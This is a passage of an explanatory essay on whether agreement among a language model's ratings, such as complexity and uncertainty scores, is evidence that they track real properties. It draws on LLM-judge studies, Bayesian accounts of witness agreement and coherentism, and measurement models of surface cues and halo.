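# Coherence among a model's judgments as evidence that they track real properties

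## What it means for a model's ratings to agree and to track something

People increasingly use large language models, which are programs that learn to predict text, to grade essays, estimate the probabilities of future events, and score questions or arguments on numerical scales. Often nobody has a right answer to check a score against, but anyone can ask the model several related questions and see whether its answers fit together. Coherence is agreement among a model's judgments on related questions, either because logic or probability requires it or because the properties being judged are related in a way that leads one to expect it.

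Suppose a model rates 100 questions for complexity on a scale from 0 to 10. In separate sessions, where it cannot see those ratings, it rates the same questions for how uncertain their answers are. The questions with high complexity ratings mostly have high uncertainty ratings too, so the two sets of ratings correlate. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. For example, if four questions have complexity ratings of 2, 4, 6 and 8 and uncertainty ratings of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the ratings have a correlation of 1, even though no question has the same score on both scales.

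### Two explanations of the same correlation

Perhaps the model responds to properties the questions really have. Complex questions may tend to be harder to settle, and the ratings may reflect both how complex a question is and how hard it is to settle. The ratings would then track both properties. A judgment tracks a property when it changes because the property changes, and not merely because something correlated with it does. A thermometer tracks the temperature of a room, but a calendar doesn't, even though in most countries one could use it to guess the temperature fairly well.

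Alternatively, both ratings could follow a surface cue, a feature of the wording or format, such as length or technical vocabulary, that can drive a rating without the model assessing the property. If the word "quantum" raises both a model's complexity rating and its uncertainty rating, the two will correlate even if every question came from a school textbook and had a known answer.

An and Wang (2026) report a similar case from data science courses in *Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty*. Two models wrote 378 multiple-choice questions, each with a difficulty label and a level on Bloom's Taxonomy, a ranking of mental tasks that starts with plain recall. The two labels correlated at 0.90. Students then answered 311 of the questions, giving 7,888 responses, and the share of wrong answers correlated at 0.06 with the difficulty label and 0.02 with the Bloom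 level. Questions with higher difficulty labels tended to be longer, have longer answer options and contain digits. The study has two weaknesses as a test of tracking. The models produced both labels together rather than in separate sessions, and about 70% of the questions drew no wrong answers, which left little variation for any label to predict. Even so, nobody could have inferred from the correlation between the labels how weakly the difficulty label would correlate with students' errors.

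The share of wrong answers in that study is an external criterion, meaning a measure of the property, or of something the property should predict, that does not come from the model under test. Where such a criterion exists, researchers can check the ratings against it. Ratings are harder to assess without one. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a test of accuracy cannot include "humans have free will" or a claim about a global recession by 2050, although these are the kinds of claims on which one would like to know a model's view. The outcome eventually provides a criterion for a long-range forecast, but too late to help whoever has to act on it. For this reason, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built 3,000 coherence checks on forecasts that resolve in 2028.

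Models' self-reports fall somewhere in between. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares questionnaire answers with ratings of 2,500 responses to behavioral prompts. It uses human ratings as the main criterion because model judges might share biases with the models they rate. A second model may therefore not be a sufficiently external check. And if a model reports on an inner state with no agreed behavioral sign, it is unclear what the human raters should rate.

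### Three kinds of coherence

People use "consistent" and "coherent" for at least three different relations among judgments, and the difference matters for what each can show.

Logic and probability constrain sets of answers. The probabilities of A and not-A must add up to 1, and if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) restates the classical argument for such constraints, which is that violating them leaves the judge open to a sure loss. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, a forecaster gives both major US parties a 60% chance of winning the same presidential election. A bettor can sell it a ticket on each party for $0.60 that pays $1 if that party wins, taking in $1.20 and paying out at most $1. Economists call this guaranteed gain an arbitrage profit, and it is zero when the probabilities are coherent.

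A subtler constraint is the law of total probability. Let X be a claim in a news report and let z stand for the possible kinds of source, careful or careless. Then

P(X) = Σ P(z) · P(X | z),

that is, the probability of the claim must equal its probability given each kind of source, weighted by how likely each kind is. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, asked seven recent models for all these numbers in separate calls. On average GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the sum of its own parts by 1.5 percentage points and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9, while several other models did clearly worse. A violation proves that at least one of the numbers is wrong. The absence of a violation proves much less, since a model could have every number wrong in a matching way.

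A second kind of coherence is stability, which means that a model gives the same answer when someone repeats or rewords a question. Stability is one form of reliability, the degree to which a measurement repeats or agrees with itself. A bathroom scale that shows 70 kg three times in a row for the same person is reliable. Repeating a question exposes the randomness in how a model generates text, while rewording it also exposes sensitivity to phrasing. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) therefore measured both for 25 model judges, using pairs of instructions such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?"

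Unstable answers can be mistaken for violations of the rules of probability. In the study by Potash, GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap between the direct answer and the sum, 0.26 in log-odds, or roughly 6 percentage points for probabilities near one half. Across three wordings of some items, GLM's gaps scattered around zero, and the part that persisted was indistinguishable from zero. Gemini's gaps stayed when the wording changed. Averaging over several wordings would therefore remove much of GLM's gap but little of Gemini's.

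The correlation between complexity and uncertainty is of a third kind, an expected statistical relation between different properties. Psychologists call the set of such expected relations around a concept its nomological network. They test a measure partly by checking whether it correlates with what theory predicts it should, and not with what theory treats as separate. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) proposes the same test for measures of what models can do, under which scores for reasoning should correlate with scores for working memory but not with scores for social intelligence.

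Only logical coherence and stability are norms that a perfect judge must meet. A perfect judge's probabilities add up, and its answers stay the same when a question is reworded without changing its meaning, though it is sometimes arguable whether two wordings mean the same thing. No such norm links complexity to uncertainty. Explaining why solar eclipses recur in a cycle of about eighteen years is complex, because it requires fitting together three different lunar periods, but astronomers settled the answer long ago. Whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd is a simple question, adapted from an example in Herrmann and Levinstein, that nobody can answer. A judge who correctly rated 100 questions of these two kinds would produce a strong negative correlation between complexity and uncertainty.

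The right correlation between two ratings depends on which questions are in the set, and a model can err by showing too much correlation as well as too little. In *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026) had twelve models rate statements such as "Dogs are mammals" for prevalence (how likely a dog is to be a mammal) and cue validity (how likely a mammal is to be a dog). On one set of statements, the two ratings correlated negatively for eleven of the twelve models. On a second set, they correlated positively for all but the two reasoning models. The results differed because the first set contained many reversed statements, such as "Mammals are dogs", which set the two properties against each other by design, and the second contained few.

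### How training on text could produce either pattern

A language model learns by making the next word of its training text more probable, which rewards any regularity that helps prediction, including ones that have little to do with truth. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) argues that being likely is neither necessary nor sufficient for being true, because rare events happen and a falsehood that people repeat often enough becomes probable text. The paper uses a well-known example from image recognition, in which a program learns to tell cows from camels on photographs where most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. The program learns the color of the ground, memorizes the exceptions, and then fails on new pictures of cows on beaches. A model could take a similar shortcut on the 100 questions. Writers on technical subjects often use words like "complex" and "debated" close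 together, and a model could learn that association without weighing a question.

There is some evidence that models have internal structure that would support such a shortcut. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) examined how open models represent 360 words along 32 scales, such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard. The scales overlap inside the models much as they do in people's ratings. When the researchers altered a model's internal state to shift a word along one scale, the word's ratings on neighboring scales moved too. In their illustration, pushing "piano" toward beautiful also makes the model more likely to call it soft, although nothing about pianos has changed. If complexity and uncertainty lie close together in the same way, anything that raises one rating will tend to raise the other. However, the experiment did not test those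 two scales, and the 70-billion-parameter model showed much less spillover than the 3-billion one and was also harder to steer directly.

None of this rules out tracking. Herrmann and Levinstein call it a mistake to infer how a system works from what it was trained to do. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and humans track the truth in some domains because doing so helped them reproduce. Similarly, a model might learn to represent which questions are really open because that improves its predictions of what people write about them. The people who wrote the training text had contact with the world and often corrected their beliefs as a result. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, describes this as an inherited constraint but stresses that once training ends, new facts cannot affect the output of a model that works from text alone, without search or other tools.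 If someone proves a conjecture the following month, such a model will still rate the question as uncertain.

Researchers have found both patterns in older models. People distinguish what is true of a thing because of the kind of thing it is (airplanes have wings) from what is merely common (airplanes carry passengers). Properties of the first sort are usually also more common, so a model could seem to draw the distinction when it is only tracking how common a property is. Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2024), in *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction*, tested models on 208 such statements. In six early models, the distinction largely disappeared once the researchers controlled for how common the property was. Under the same prompts, GPT-3.5's truth ratings barely retained the distinction, while GPT-4's retained it strongly. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what made the difference,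 and GPT-4 might have relied on another correlate that the study did not control for. But the result counts against any general claim that learning from text can yield only word association.

### Three claims that coherence might support

Someone could cite the correlation between complexity and uncertainty to support any of three claims. The weakest is that the model has a stable disposition to rate these questions in much the same way each time. The second is that this disposition responds to the property, so that a more complex question gets a higher rating because it is more complex. The third is that the ratings are accurate, meaning close to the correct values.

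A model can have a stable disposition to rate things a certain way without its ratings tracking a real property. A bathroom scale stuck at 70 kg gives the same reading every time, whoever stands on it. Similarly, *Interrupting the Loop* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5, as a judge of text, gave very repeatable scores on one dimension, largely because it scored almost everything zero. Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure in *JudgeSense* gives a perfect score to a judge that gets every item wrong, as long as its wrong answers are the same under both wordings.

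Whether a disposition responds to the property is a question of validity, the extent to which a measurement reflects what it is said to measure. A spelling test may measure spelling well and give repeatable scores, but it is still a poor measure of intelligence. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The concept of validity*, set two conditions: the attribute must exist, and variation in it must cause variation in the scores. The second condition is close to the definition of tracking, but the first is easy to overlook. "Complexity", for example, may cover several things, such as the number of steps in an answer, the number of considerations that bear on it, and the difficulty of the wording. A model could track one of these while its users have another in mind.

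A measure can track a property without being accurate. A scale that always reads 3 kg too high still tracks weight. Model graders show a somewhat similar pattern. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found that twelve of them correlated with human essay scores at similar levels, between 0.47 and 0.56, yet differed in average severity by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. A measure can also be accurate without tracking the property, at least for a while. The cow classifier gets nearly everything right until it is given a photo of a cow on a beach.

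The Brier score is a common measure of how accurate probabilities are. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80% for rain scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Some kinds of coherence support these claims more than others. Stability under repetition and rewording is direct evidence of a stable disposition. Logical coherence goes a little further, because a model whose probabilities fit together across many related questions is probably not answering each one at random. But it doesn't establish what the answers are about. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that "believed by most Westerners" can satisfy the same coherence tests as "true", so a model that reported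 what most Westerners believe instead of what is true could pass them. The correlation between complexity and uncertainty is harder to interpret, because we would expect it whether the model was tracking a real property or responding to surface cues. How strongly it supports tracking depends on how probable the same correlation would be if the model were responding to the wording alone.

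## What probability theory says about agreement as evidence

If two people separately tell the police the same story, their agreement usually makes the story more believable. Philosophers have worked out in some detail when agreement should have this effect, partly because some of them hoped to justify ordinary beliefs by how well they agree with each other. Much of what they found also applies to agreement among a model's ratings.

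### The witness argument

The philosopher C. I. Lewis set out the argument in 1946, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*. In his example, several rather unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story. Each report alone may do little to confirm the story, which may have been improbable to begin with. But a witness who wasn't telling the truth could have told any of a huge number of stories, so it would be a remarkable coincidence for several of them to tell the same one. Lewis compared this to repeatedly drawing the only white marble from a very large number of marbles. The agreement is much less surprising if the witnesses are telling the truth, so it makes their story probable.

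Lewis used the argument to defend memory. A faint recollection from the age of five may deserve little trust, but many recollections that fit together may deserve a good deal. In 1985 Laurence BonJour used the argument for a bolder purpose, to support coherentism, the theory that our beliefs are justified by how well they fit together. An old objection to coherentism is that beliefs could fit together perfectly and have nothing to do with reality. BonJour answered that many beliefs simply occur to us when we look around, and that if these arise independently of one another, their agreement is like that of the witnesses.

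Lewis and BonJour disagreed about how credible witnesses must be for their agreement to count as evidence, as Roche explains in *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*. Lewis held that each report needs some credibility of its own, and that the coherence of a novel or a daydream gives us no reason to believe it. BonJour held that it is enough for the reports to be independent, even if all the witnesses are known liars.

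### Independent reports and copied ones

Suppose that, before anyone testifies, the claim that Smith committed a robbery has a probability of 0.1. A witness will accuse Smith with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. Bayes' rule tells us how to revise a probability when we get new evidence, and it is easiest to apply to odds. We multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The odds start at 1 to 9 and the ratio is 0.6/0.2 = 3, so one accusation brings the odds to 3 to 9, a probability of 0.25. A second, independent accusation brings them to 9 to 9, a probability of 0.5.

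"Independent" has a special meaning here. Anyone who hears the first accusation should think the second more likely, since both are more likely if Smith did it. What the calculation requires is that the reports be independent given the truth. Once we know whether Smith did it, the first report must tell us nothing more about whether the second will occur. With A for the claim and E₁ and E₂ for the reports,

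P(E₂ | E₁, A) = P(E₂ | A) and P(E₂ | E₁, not-A) = P(E₂ | not-A).

If the second witness always copies the first, the second accusation is certain to follow the first whether or not Smith is guilty, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability of guilt stays at 0.25. If the second witness copies half the time and otherwise testifies independently, the second accusation follows the first with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 if Smith is guilty and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if he is innocent. The odds of guilt rise only from 3:9 to 4:9, a probability of about 0.31.

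| Second witness | Probability that both accuse Smith | Probability that Smith did it, given both accusations |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.072 | 0.50 |
| Copies half the time | 0.156 | 0.31 |
| Always copies | 0.240 | 0.25 |

Witnesses agree most often when one copies the other, which is also when their agreement is the weakest evidence. The middle row also applies to a detective who thinks there is a 0.5 probability that the second witness just copies the first. If both witnesses accuse Smith, the detective should become more confident that Smith did it, but should also raise the probability of copying from 0.5 to 0.77, because copiers agree more often than independent witnesses do.

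Wheeler and Scheines, in *Coherence and Confirmation Through Causation*, make the same point about causes. Two witnesses say that Mrs. White killed Dr. Black, and the police then learn that one of them was not at the scene and only repeated what the other had said. The statements agree as well as before, but Black's murder no longer explains why they agree. In another example, Black inherited money, which gave White a motive, and a newspaper reported that Black was rich. These two pieces of evidence fit together well, but once the police know about the inheritance, the newspaper report adds nothing to the case against White. White's recent bankruptcy is unrelated to the inheritance, yet it may add more to the case than another witness would.

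Wheeler and Scheines conclude that one should compare the correlation between two pieces of evidence with the correlation that remains if the hypothesis is true, rather than consider the first alone. They measure association by dividing the probability of both pieces of evidence by the product of their separate probabilities, and they divide the value given the hypothesis by the overall value. In the table's three cases this ratio is 0.80, 0.49 and 0.40, which puts the cases in the same order as their final probabilities. They prove that the orders must match when the pieces of evidence are equally strong individually.

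### Whether each report must carry some weight alone

Now suppose each witness would accuse Smith with probability 0.4 whether or not Smith did it. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the probability that Smith did it stays at 0.1 however many witnesses accuse him. More generally, if reports are independent given the truth and no single report changes the probability of a claim, all of them together don't change it either. Under those conditions, Lewis was right that agreement can only strengthen credibility that reports already have. Michael Huemer gave the first argument of this kind against BonJour in 1997, and Erik Olsson gave a more general proof in 2002, according to Olsson's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

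Roche imagines ten equally likely suspects and twenty independent witnesses who all name one of them, Smith. If each witness is worthless in the sense just described, the probability that Smith is guilty remains 0.1 despite their agreement. This is because such agreement, though very unlikely, is equally unlikely whether or not Smith is guilty.

Shogenji and Olsson suggest that the result seems wrong because we imagine more reliable witnesses. Suppose a witness is equally likely to always tell the truth or always lie, and that liars choose at random among the nine innocent suspects. Such a witness names Smith with probability 1/2 if Smith is guilty and 1/18 if not. The likelihood ratio is 9, so one report raises the probability that Smith is guilty from 0.1 to 0.5, and a second raises it to 0.9. A witness would be worthless only if they were nine times as likely to be a liar as a truth-teller.

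The calculation assumes that liars scatter their accusations. If every liar names Smith whenever Smith is innocent, a witness accuses Smith with probability 1/2 whether or not he is guilty, and twenty accusations are no evidence of his guilt. Similarly, if a surface cue such as the word "quantum" raises both of a model's ratings, it makes the model's errors agree.

Huemer later decided that the 1997 argument had assumed too strict a form of independence, and Huemer (2007), in *Weak bayesian coherentism*, derived a condition under which agreement between two sources is evidence even though neither source is evidence alone. As Huemer explains in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, this happens whenever, after the first witness makes a claim, the second is more likely to make it too if it is true than if it is false. For example, suppose each witness accuses Smith half the time regardless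 of guilt, but after one accusation the other witness also accuses Smith with probability 0.9 if Smith is guilty and 0.5 if not. Two accusations then raise the probability that Smith is guilty from 0.1 to about 0.17.

Under the same assumptions, however, the probability also rises to 0.17 if both witnesses stay silent, and Huemer shows that some version of this problem always arises. The proposed solution is to redefine a report that carries no weight alone as one that changes nothing when the other witness fails to confirm it. But if a report raises the probability when confirmed and changes nothing otherwise, then hearing it raises the probability slightly before we know what the other witness will say. By the usual definition, the report therefore carries some weight alone, as Lewis required.

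Duddy (2013), in *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism*, shows that the negative results also do not apply when testimonies agree on incidental details.

### More coherent but less likely to be true

In 1994 Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued that making a set of beliefs more coherent can make it less likely that all of them are true. In their example, which Olsson (2002) summarizes in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, a detective has strong evidence that a Mr. Dunnit committed a murder, but a credible witness reports seeing Dunnit two hundred miles away at the time. The detective then finds good evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin, which would explain the conflict. But the twin's existence is another claim that could be false, and adding a claim to a set can't make it more likely that the whole set is true.

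Olsson replies that the relevant probability is that of the claims given the evidence for them, and that the detective gained new evidence along with the new claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a simpler example, in which Jane reports that Tweety is a bird, Carl reports that Tweety cannot fly, and Rick then reports that Tweety is a penguin.

For example, suppose Tweety is one of 100 animals, consisting of 2 penguins, 1 ostrich, 47 birds that fly and 50 dogs. Each person, independently, is four times as likely to make their report if it is true as if it is false. Before anyone speaks, the probability that Tweety is a flightless bird is 0.03 and the probability that it is a penguin is 0.02, so the longer story is less probable, as Klein and Warfield say. After the first two reports, the probability that both are true is about 0.11. After Rick's report, the probability that all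 three are true is about 0.24.

This works only if Rick's report depends on what Tweety is. If Rick knew nothing about Tweety and would have suggested a penguin to anyone who had heard the first two reports, the probability that all three claims are true would be 0.07, below the 0.11 for the first two. A language model can often write a plausible explanation of how two of its answers fit together. If it would have written one whether or not the answers were right, adding it makes the set more coherent but less likely to be entirely true.

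### The impossibility results

Suppose the witnesses are independent and each carries some weight. Is a more coherent set of reports then always more likely to be true, other things being equal? To answer this, we need a measure of coherence. One candidate is the overlap between two claims, P(A and B) / P(A or B), which is 1 whenever two witnesses say exactly the same thing. Tomoji Shogenji proposed another in 1999:

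P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B)).

This measure is higher when witnesses agree on something less probable. Two witnesses who name the same person score 10 if the prior probability of that person's guilt is 0.1 and about 3.3 if it is 0.3.

Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, proves that no informative measure can guarantee a higher probability of truth even when two witnesses simply make the same claim. In Olsson's model the reports are independent given the truth. Each witness is fully reliable with probability r and otherwise guesses, making the claim with a probability equal to its prior probability, h. The measure of coherence may depend only on the probabilities of what the witnesses report. "Other things being equal" means that r must be the same in the cases we compare, while h may differ. The probability of the claim after both reports is then

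(h + r(1 − h))² / (h + r²(1 − h)).

A smaller prior h has two opposing effects. The claim starts out less probable, but guessers are also less likely to agree on it by accident. With r = 0.5, agreement on a claim with a prior of 0.1 makes it 93% probable, while agreement on a claim with a prior of 0.3 makes it 89% probable. With r = 0.1, the order reverses, to 33% and 45%. A measure that rates agreement on the less probable claim as more coherent therefore fails when r = 0.1, and one that rates it as less coherent fails when r = 0.5. Olsson shows that any measure that distinguishes between cases of this kind has such a counterexample. The overlap measure avoids this problem because it gives every such case a score of 1, so it cannot help us decide which agreement to trust more.

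Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published a different impossibility result in 2003. The version in Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, holds more things equal, including the prior probability that all the reports are true. They define a witness's reliability as 1 minus the probability of a false report divided by the probability of a true one, which for the witnesses who accused Smith would be 1 − 0.2/0.6, or about 0.67. They then compare two sets of three claims:

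| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability that all three are true | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Exactly one is false | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Exactly two are false | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| All three are false | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Probability that all are true after reports, reliability 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Probability that all are true after reports, reliability 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

Whichever set we call more coherent is less likely to be wholly true at one of the two levels of reliability. Bovens and Hartmann conclude that four assumptions cannot all hold: that coherence applies to sets of any size, that it depends only on the probabilities of the claims, that we can rank any two sets by it, and that more of it means a higher probability of truth, other things being equal. They would give up the third and accept that some sets are not comparable. Olsson objects that a measure could avoid their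 counterexample by scoring the two sets as equally coherent. This works only if the fourth assumption does not also require equally coherent sets to be equally probable.

Several replies dispute what should be held equal. Shogenji argued that one should compare only sets whose individual claims are equally strong, meaning that their prior probabilities have the same product. With that product fixed, Shogenji's measure rises exactly when the prior probability that all the claims are true rises. Schupbach (2015) includes the same condition in a "possibility result" for that measure. Olsson objects that the prior probabilities partly determine how coherent the claims are, so they aren't among the "other things" to be held equal. Shogenji still concluded that coherence has no bearing of its own on whether an individual belief is true.

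Huemer (2006), in a review of Olsson's book *Against Coherence*, questions the assumption that coherence depends only on what the reports claim. One witness who repeats an improbable story does not make it much more coherent, but if several witnesses each told it, their reports would be impressively coherent. A measure based only on the content of the reports must treat the two cases alike.

The theorems also don't show how often coherence and truth go together. In Staffan Angere's computer simulations, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a more coherent set was usually also more probable, for almost every measure of coherence that philosophers have seriously proposed.

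For a model's ratings, it is more useful to ask whether agreement makes the source more likely to be reliable. Olsson and Stefan Schubert found that it does in a standard case, by some measures of coherence, although Schubert later proved that no measure guarantees this in general. In Olsson's two-witness model with r = 0.5, agreement on the claim with a prior of 0.1 makes it 85% probable that a given witness is reliable, compared with 68% for the claim with a prior of 0.3. With r = 0.1, the figures are 17% and 12%. Agreement on the less expected claim is thus better evidence of reliability in both cases, although when r = 0.1 that claim still ends up less probable than the other.

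### Bayes' rule applied to a model's ratings

We can ask the same question about the model that rated 100 questions for complexity and uncertainty. Let T be the hypothesis that its ratings track these properties, S the hypothesis that they follow surface cues, and C the coherence we observe. Then

P(T | C) / P(S | C) = P(T) / P(S) × P(C | T) / P(C | S).

Coherence among a model's judgments changes the odds that it tracks real properties only through the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing that coherence if the model tracks the properties divided by the probability of seeing it if the model doesn't. Suppose the model is equally likely to track the properties or to follow surface cues, and that a strong positive correlation between its judgments has a probability of 0.9 in the first case and 0.8 in the second. Finding the correlation then raises the probability of tracking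 from 0.5 to only about 0.53. If the correlation had a probability of 0.1 under surface cues, finding it would raise the probability of tracking to 0.9.

The first pair of figures seems closer to the truth for an ordinary set of questions, because word associations alone would probably produce the correlation too. In An and Wang's study, for instance, the labels were strongly correlated but barely predicted students' errors.

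The absence of coherence can be evidence against tracking, even if any reader of text would have predicted that coherence. With the figures of 0.9 and 0.8, failing to find the correlation lowers the probability of tracking from 0.5 to 0.33, a much larger change than finding it would have produced.

Coherence is stronger evidence that a model tracks real properties when it would be unlikely under other explanations. Suppose someone mixes complex but settled questions, like the one about eclipses, with simple but unanswerable ones, like the one about the number of stars. A model that tracks both properties should produce ratings that are negatively correlated. If the model instead responds to technical vocabulary, it will tend to rate the eclipse questions high on both scales, and a negative correlation would be surprising.

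Collecting many expected correlations is a poor substitute for finding an unexpected one. Twenty independent results, each with a probability of 0.9 under tracking and 0.8 under surface cues, would raise the probability of tracking from 0.5 to 0.91. But if question length produced the first correlation, it probably produced many of the others. After the first result, the rest would then be almost as likely under surface cues as under tracking, much as a witness who copies another is certain to repeat the first accusation.

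The calculation also compares only the hypotheses we include. A model might track one property and use surface cues for the other, or its judgments might reflect what most people believe. Coherence that is unlikely if the model uses only surface cues may be quite likely under one of these alternatives.

### How far one model's ratings resemble separate witnesses

Asking for the two ratings in separate sessions keeps the model from copying its first rating, much as separate interview rooms keep witnesses from copying each other. But the same trained network still produces both ratings from the same wording. The ratings are independent given the truth only if, once we know how complex and uncertain the question really is, knowing the complexity rating doesn't help us predict the uncertainty rating. This condition fails if any word pushes both ratings up, or if the model generally gives certain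 topics high scores.

A closer comparison for a model's judgments is one person's memories. Huemer notes that the independence of memories is especially doubtful, because someone who seems to remember one thing becomes more likely to "remember" others that fit with it. Asking a model the same question ten times is more like letting one witness repeat a story, and the repetitions add little evidence that the answer is right.

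Asking the same model different questions is more like cross-examining a witness. Lawyers ask one witness about many details because someone who made up a story may struggle to keep them consistent. A consistent account is evidence of honesty to the extent that a liar would have slipped up. Some coherence among a model's answers may also be hard to produce unless the answers track a real property. One possible example is the close fit Potash found between the best models' direct answers and the sums of their parts. A few words that push answers up or down would not usually make the numbers fit so closely, unless the answers barely depended on the kind of source. But a model that consistently reported popular opinion could produce the same fit.

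Ratings from several models are more like testimony from separate witnesses, but the models may have learned the same associations from much of the same text.

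## How ratings can agree without being valid

Witnesses may agree because they saw the same robbery or because they heard the same rumor. Measurement theory, the study of what test scores and ratings represent, has a compact way to write both possibilities for a model's ratings.

### Both explanations in one equation

Suppose that a model's rating of a question depends on the property it should measure, on a surface cue and on chance. Let T₁ be how complex the question really is, T₂ how uncertain its answer really is, and S the amount of technical vocabulary in it. The complexity rating R₁ and the uncertainty rating R₂ are then

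R₁ = a₁T₁ + b₁S + e₁

R₂ = a₂T₂ + b₂S + e₂

The weights a₁ and a₂ show how strongly each rating responds to its property, b₁ and b₂ show how strongly it responds to the cue, and e₁ and e₂ are noise unrelated to anything else. The ratings, properties and cue are all on a standardized scale, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. Write ρ for the correlation between true complexity and true uncertainty. If the cue is independent of both properties, the correlation between the two ratings is

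a₁a₂ρ + b₁b₂.

The first term comes from the properties and the second from the cue, but someone who has only the ratings can see only the sum. Suppose the properties correlate at 0.75. If a model gives each property a weight of 0.8 and the cue no weight, its ratings correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.48. If a second model gives the properties no weight and the cue a weight of 0.693 in each rating, its ratings correlate at 0.693 × 0.693, which is also 0.48. A third model with weights of 0.6 on the properties and 0.458 on the cue would reach the same total, 0.27 + 0.21 = 0.48. Asking 10,000 questions instead of 100 would only make the estimate of that correlation more precise.

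The two terms can also cancel. In a set that mixes settled questions about eclipses with unanswerable ones about the number of stars, ρ might be −0.6. If a model had weights of 0.7 on the properties and 0.6 on the cue, its ratings would then correlate at about 0.07, although the model responds quite strongly to both properties.

*Why Do Judgments on Different Person-Descriptive Attributes Correlate With One Another?* (Leising, Borgstede and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed model for judgments about people, with five mechanisms that can make them correlate. One real characteristic may cause another, as when someone who gets into fights keeps losing jobs. Two characteristics may have a common cause, as when a brain injury produces both headaches and dizziness. Two words may refer partly to the same thing, as "punctual" and "reliable" both depend on how late someone usually is. The other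 two mechanisms are how much the rater likes the person overall and how the rater tends to use the scale, such as by agreeing with any statement.

Because the words overlap, a model could use both scales to report a single real property, such as how much experts disagree about a question. The simple equation leaves out this possibility. If both ratings had weights of 0.693 on that property, their correlation would again be 0.48. The ratings would then track something real, but it would be the same property on both scales.

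Habits in using the scale, such as giving high numbers, matter less when one model rates everything. Leising and colleagues consider data in which each person has a different rater, so a rater who tends to give high numbers raises both scores for only one person. A single model with that habit adds about the same amount to the scores for all 100 questions, which leaves the correlation unchanged. The habit could still produce a correlation if different models rated different questions and someone pooled the results.

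### Controlling for the cue

If researchers can measure the cue, they can check how strongly the ratings correlate among questions that have the same amount of it. A partial correlation estimates this from all the questions at once. With r₁₂ for the correlation between the ratings, and r₁ₛ and r₂ₛ for their correlations with the cue, it is

(r₁₂ − r₁ₛr₂ₛ) / √((1 − r₁ₛ²)(1 − r₂ₛ²)).

The partial correlation stays at 0.48 for the model that tracks both properties, because its ratings do not correlate with the cue. It falls to 0 for the model that follows only the cue and is 0.34 for the model that does some of each. Controlling for the cue therefore distinguishes the two explanations when the cue is independent of the properties and researchers have measured it well.

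Researchers may control for the wrong cue, however. Suppose the ratings depend only on technical vocabulary, and the researchers control for question length, which correlates with technical vocabulary at 0.7. The partial correlation is then 0.32, two thirds of the original correlation, even though the model tracks neither property. Since a text has many features, a correlation that remains after controlling for two or three of them may still come from another.

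Controlling for a cue can also remove too much of the correlation, because some cues are signs of the property. Length, for example, can be a sign of complexity, because people often need more words to ask about a complex matter. Suppose the ratings track both properties with weights of 0.8 and give length no weight, but length correlates at 0.8 with each property. The partial correlation is then only 0.12, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model was mostly responding to length.

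Leising and colleagues describe an in-between case. A symmetrical face may lead raters to like someone, and that liking may lead them to rate the person as both more attractive and more intelligent. The attractiveness rating then partly tracks a real characteristic, while the intelligence rating is high for reasons unrelated to intelligence. Controlling for facial symmetry would remove the spurious correlation, but also much of what makes the attractiveness rating accurate.

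A model that follows only a cue may look accurate as long as the cue is a good sign of the property, as did the program that recognized cows by the ground they stood on. If the cue correlates at 0.8 with true complexity and has a weight of 0.693 in the rating, the rating correlates at 0.55 with true complexity.

### Halo

For human raters, the best-known cue of this kind is the rater's overall impression. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named its influence "halo" in 1920. Halo is correlation among a rater's scores on different properties that comes from this impression rather than from the things rated. In the equation above, the overall impression takes the place of S. *Procedures in Employment Psychology*, an early textbook, reports Thorndike's figures for one judge's ratings of 137 aviation cadets, in which intelligence correlated at 0.58 with leadership, 0.64 with character and 0.51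 with physique.

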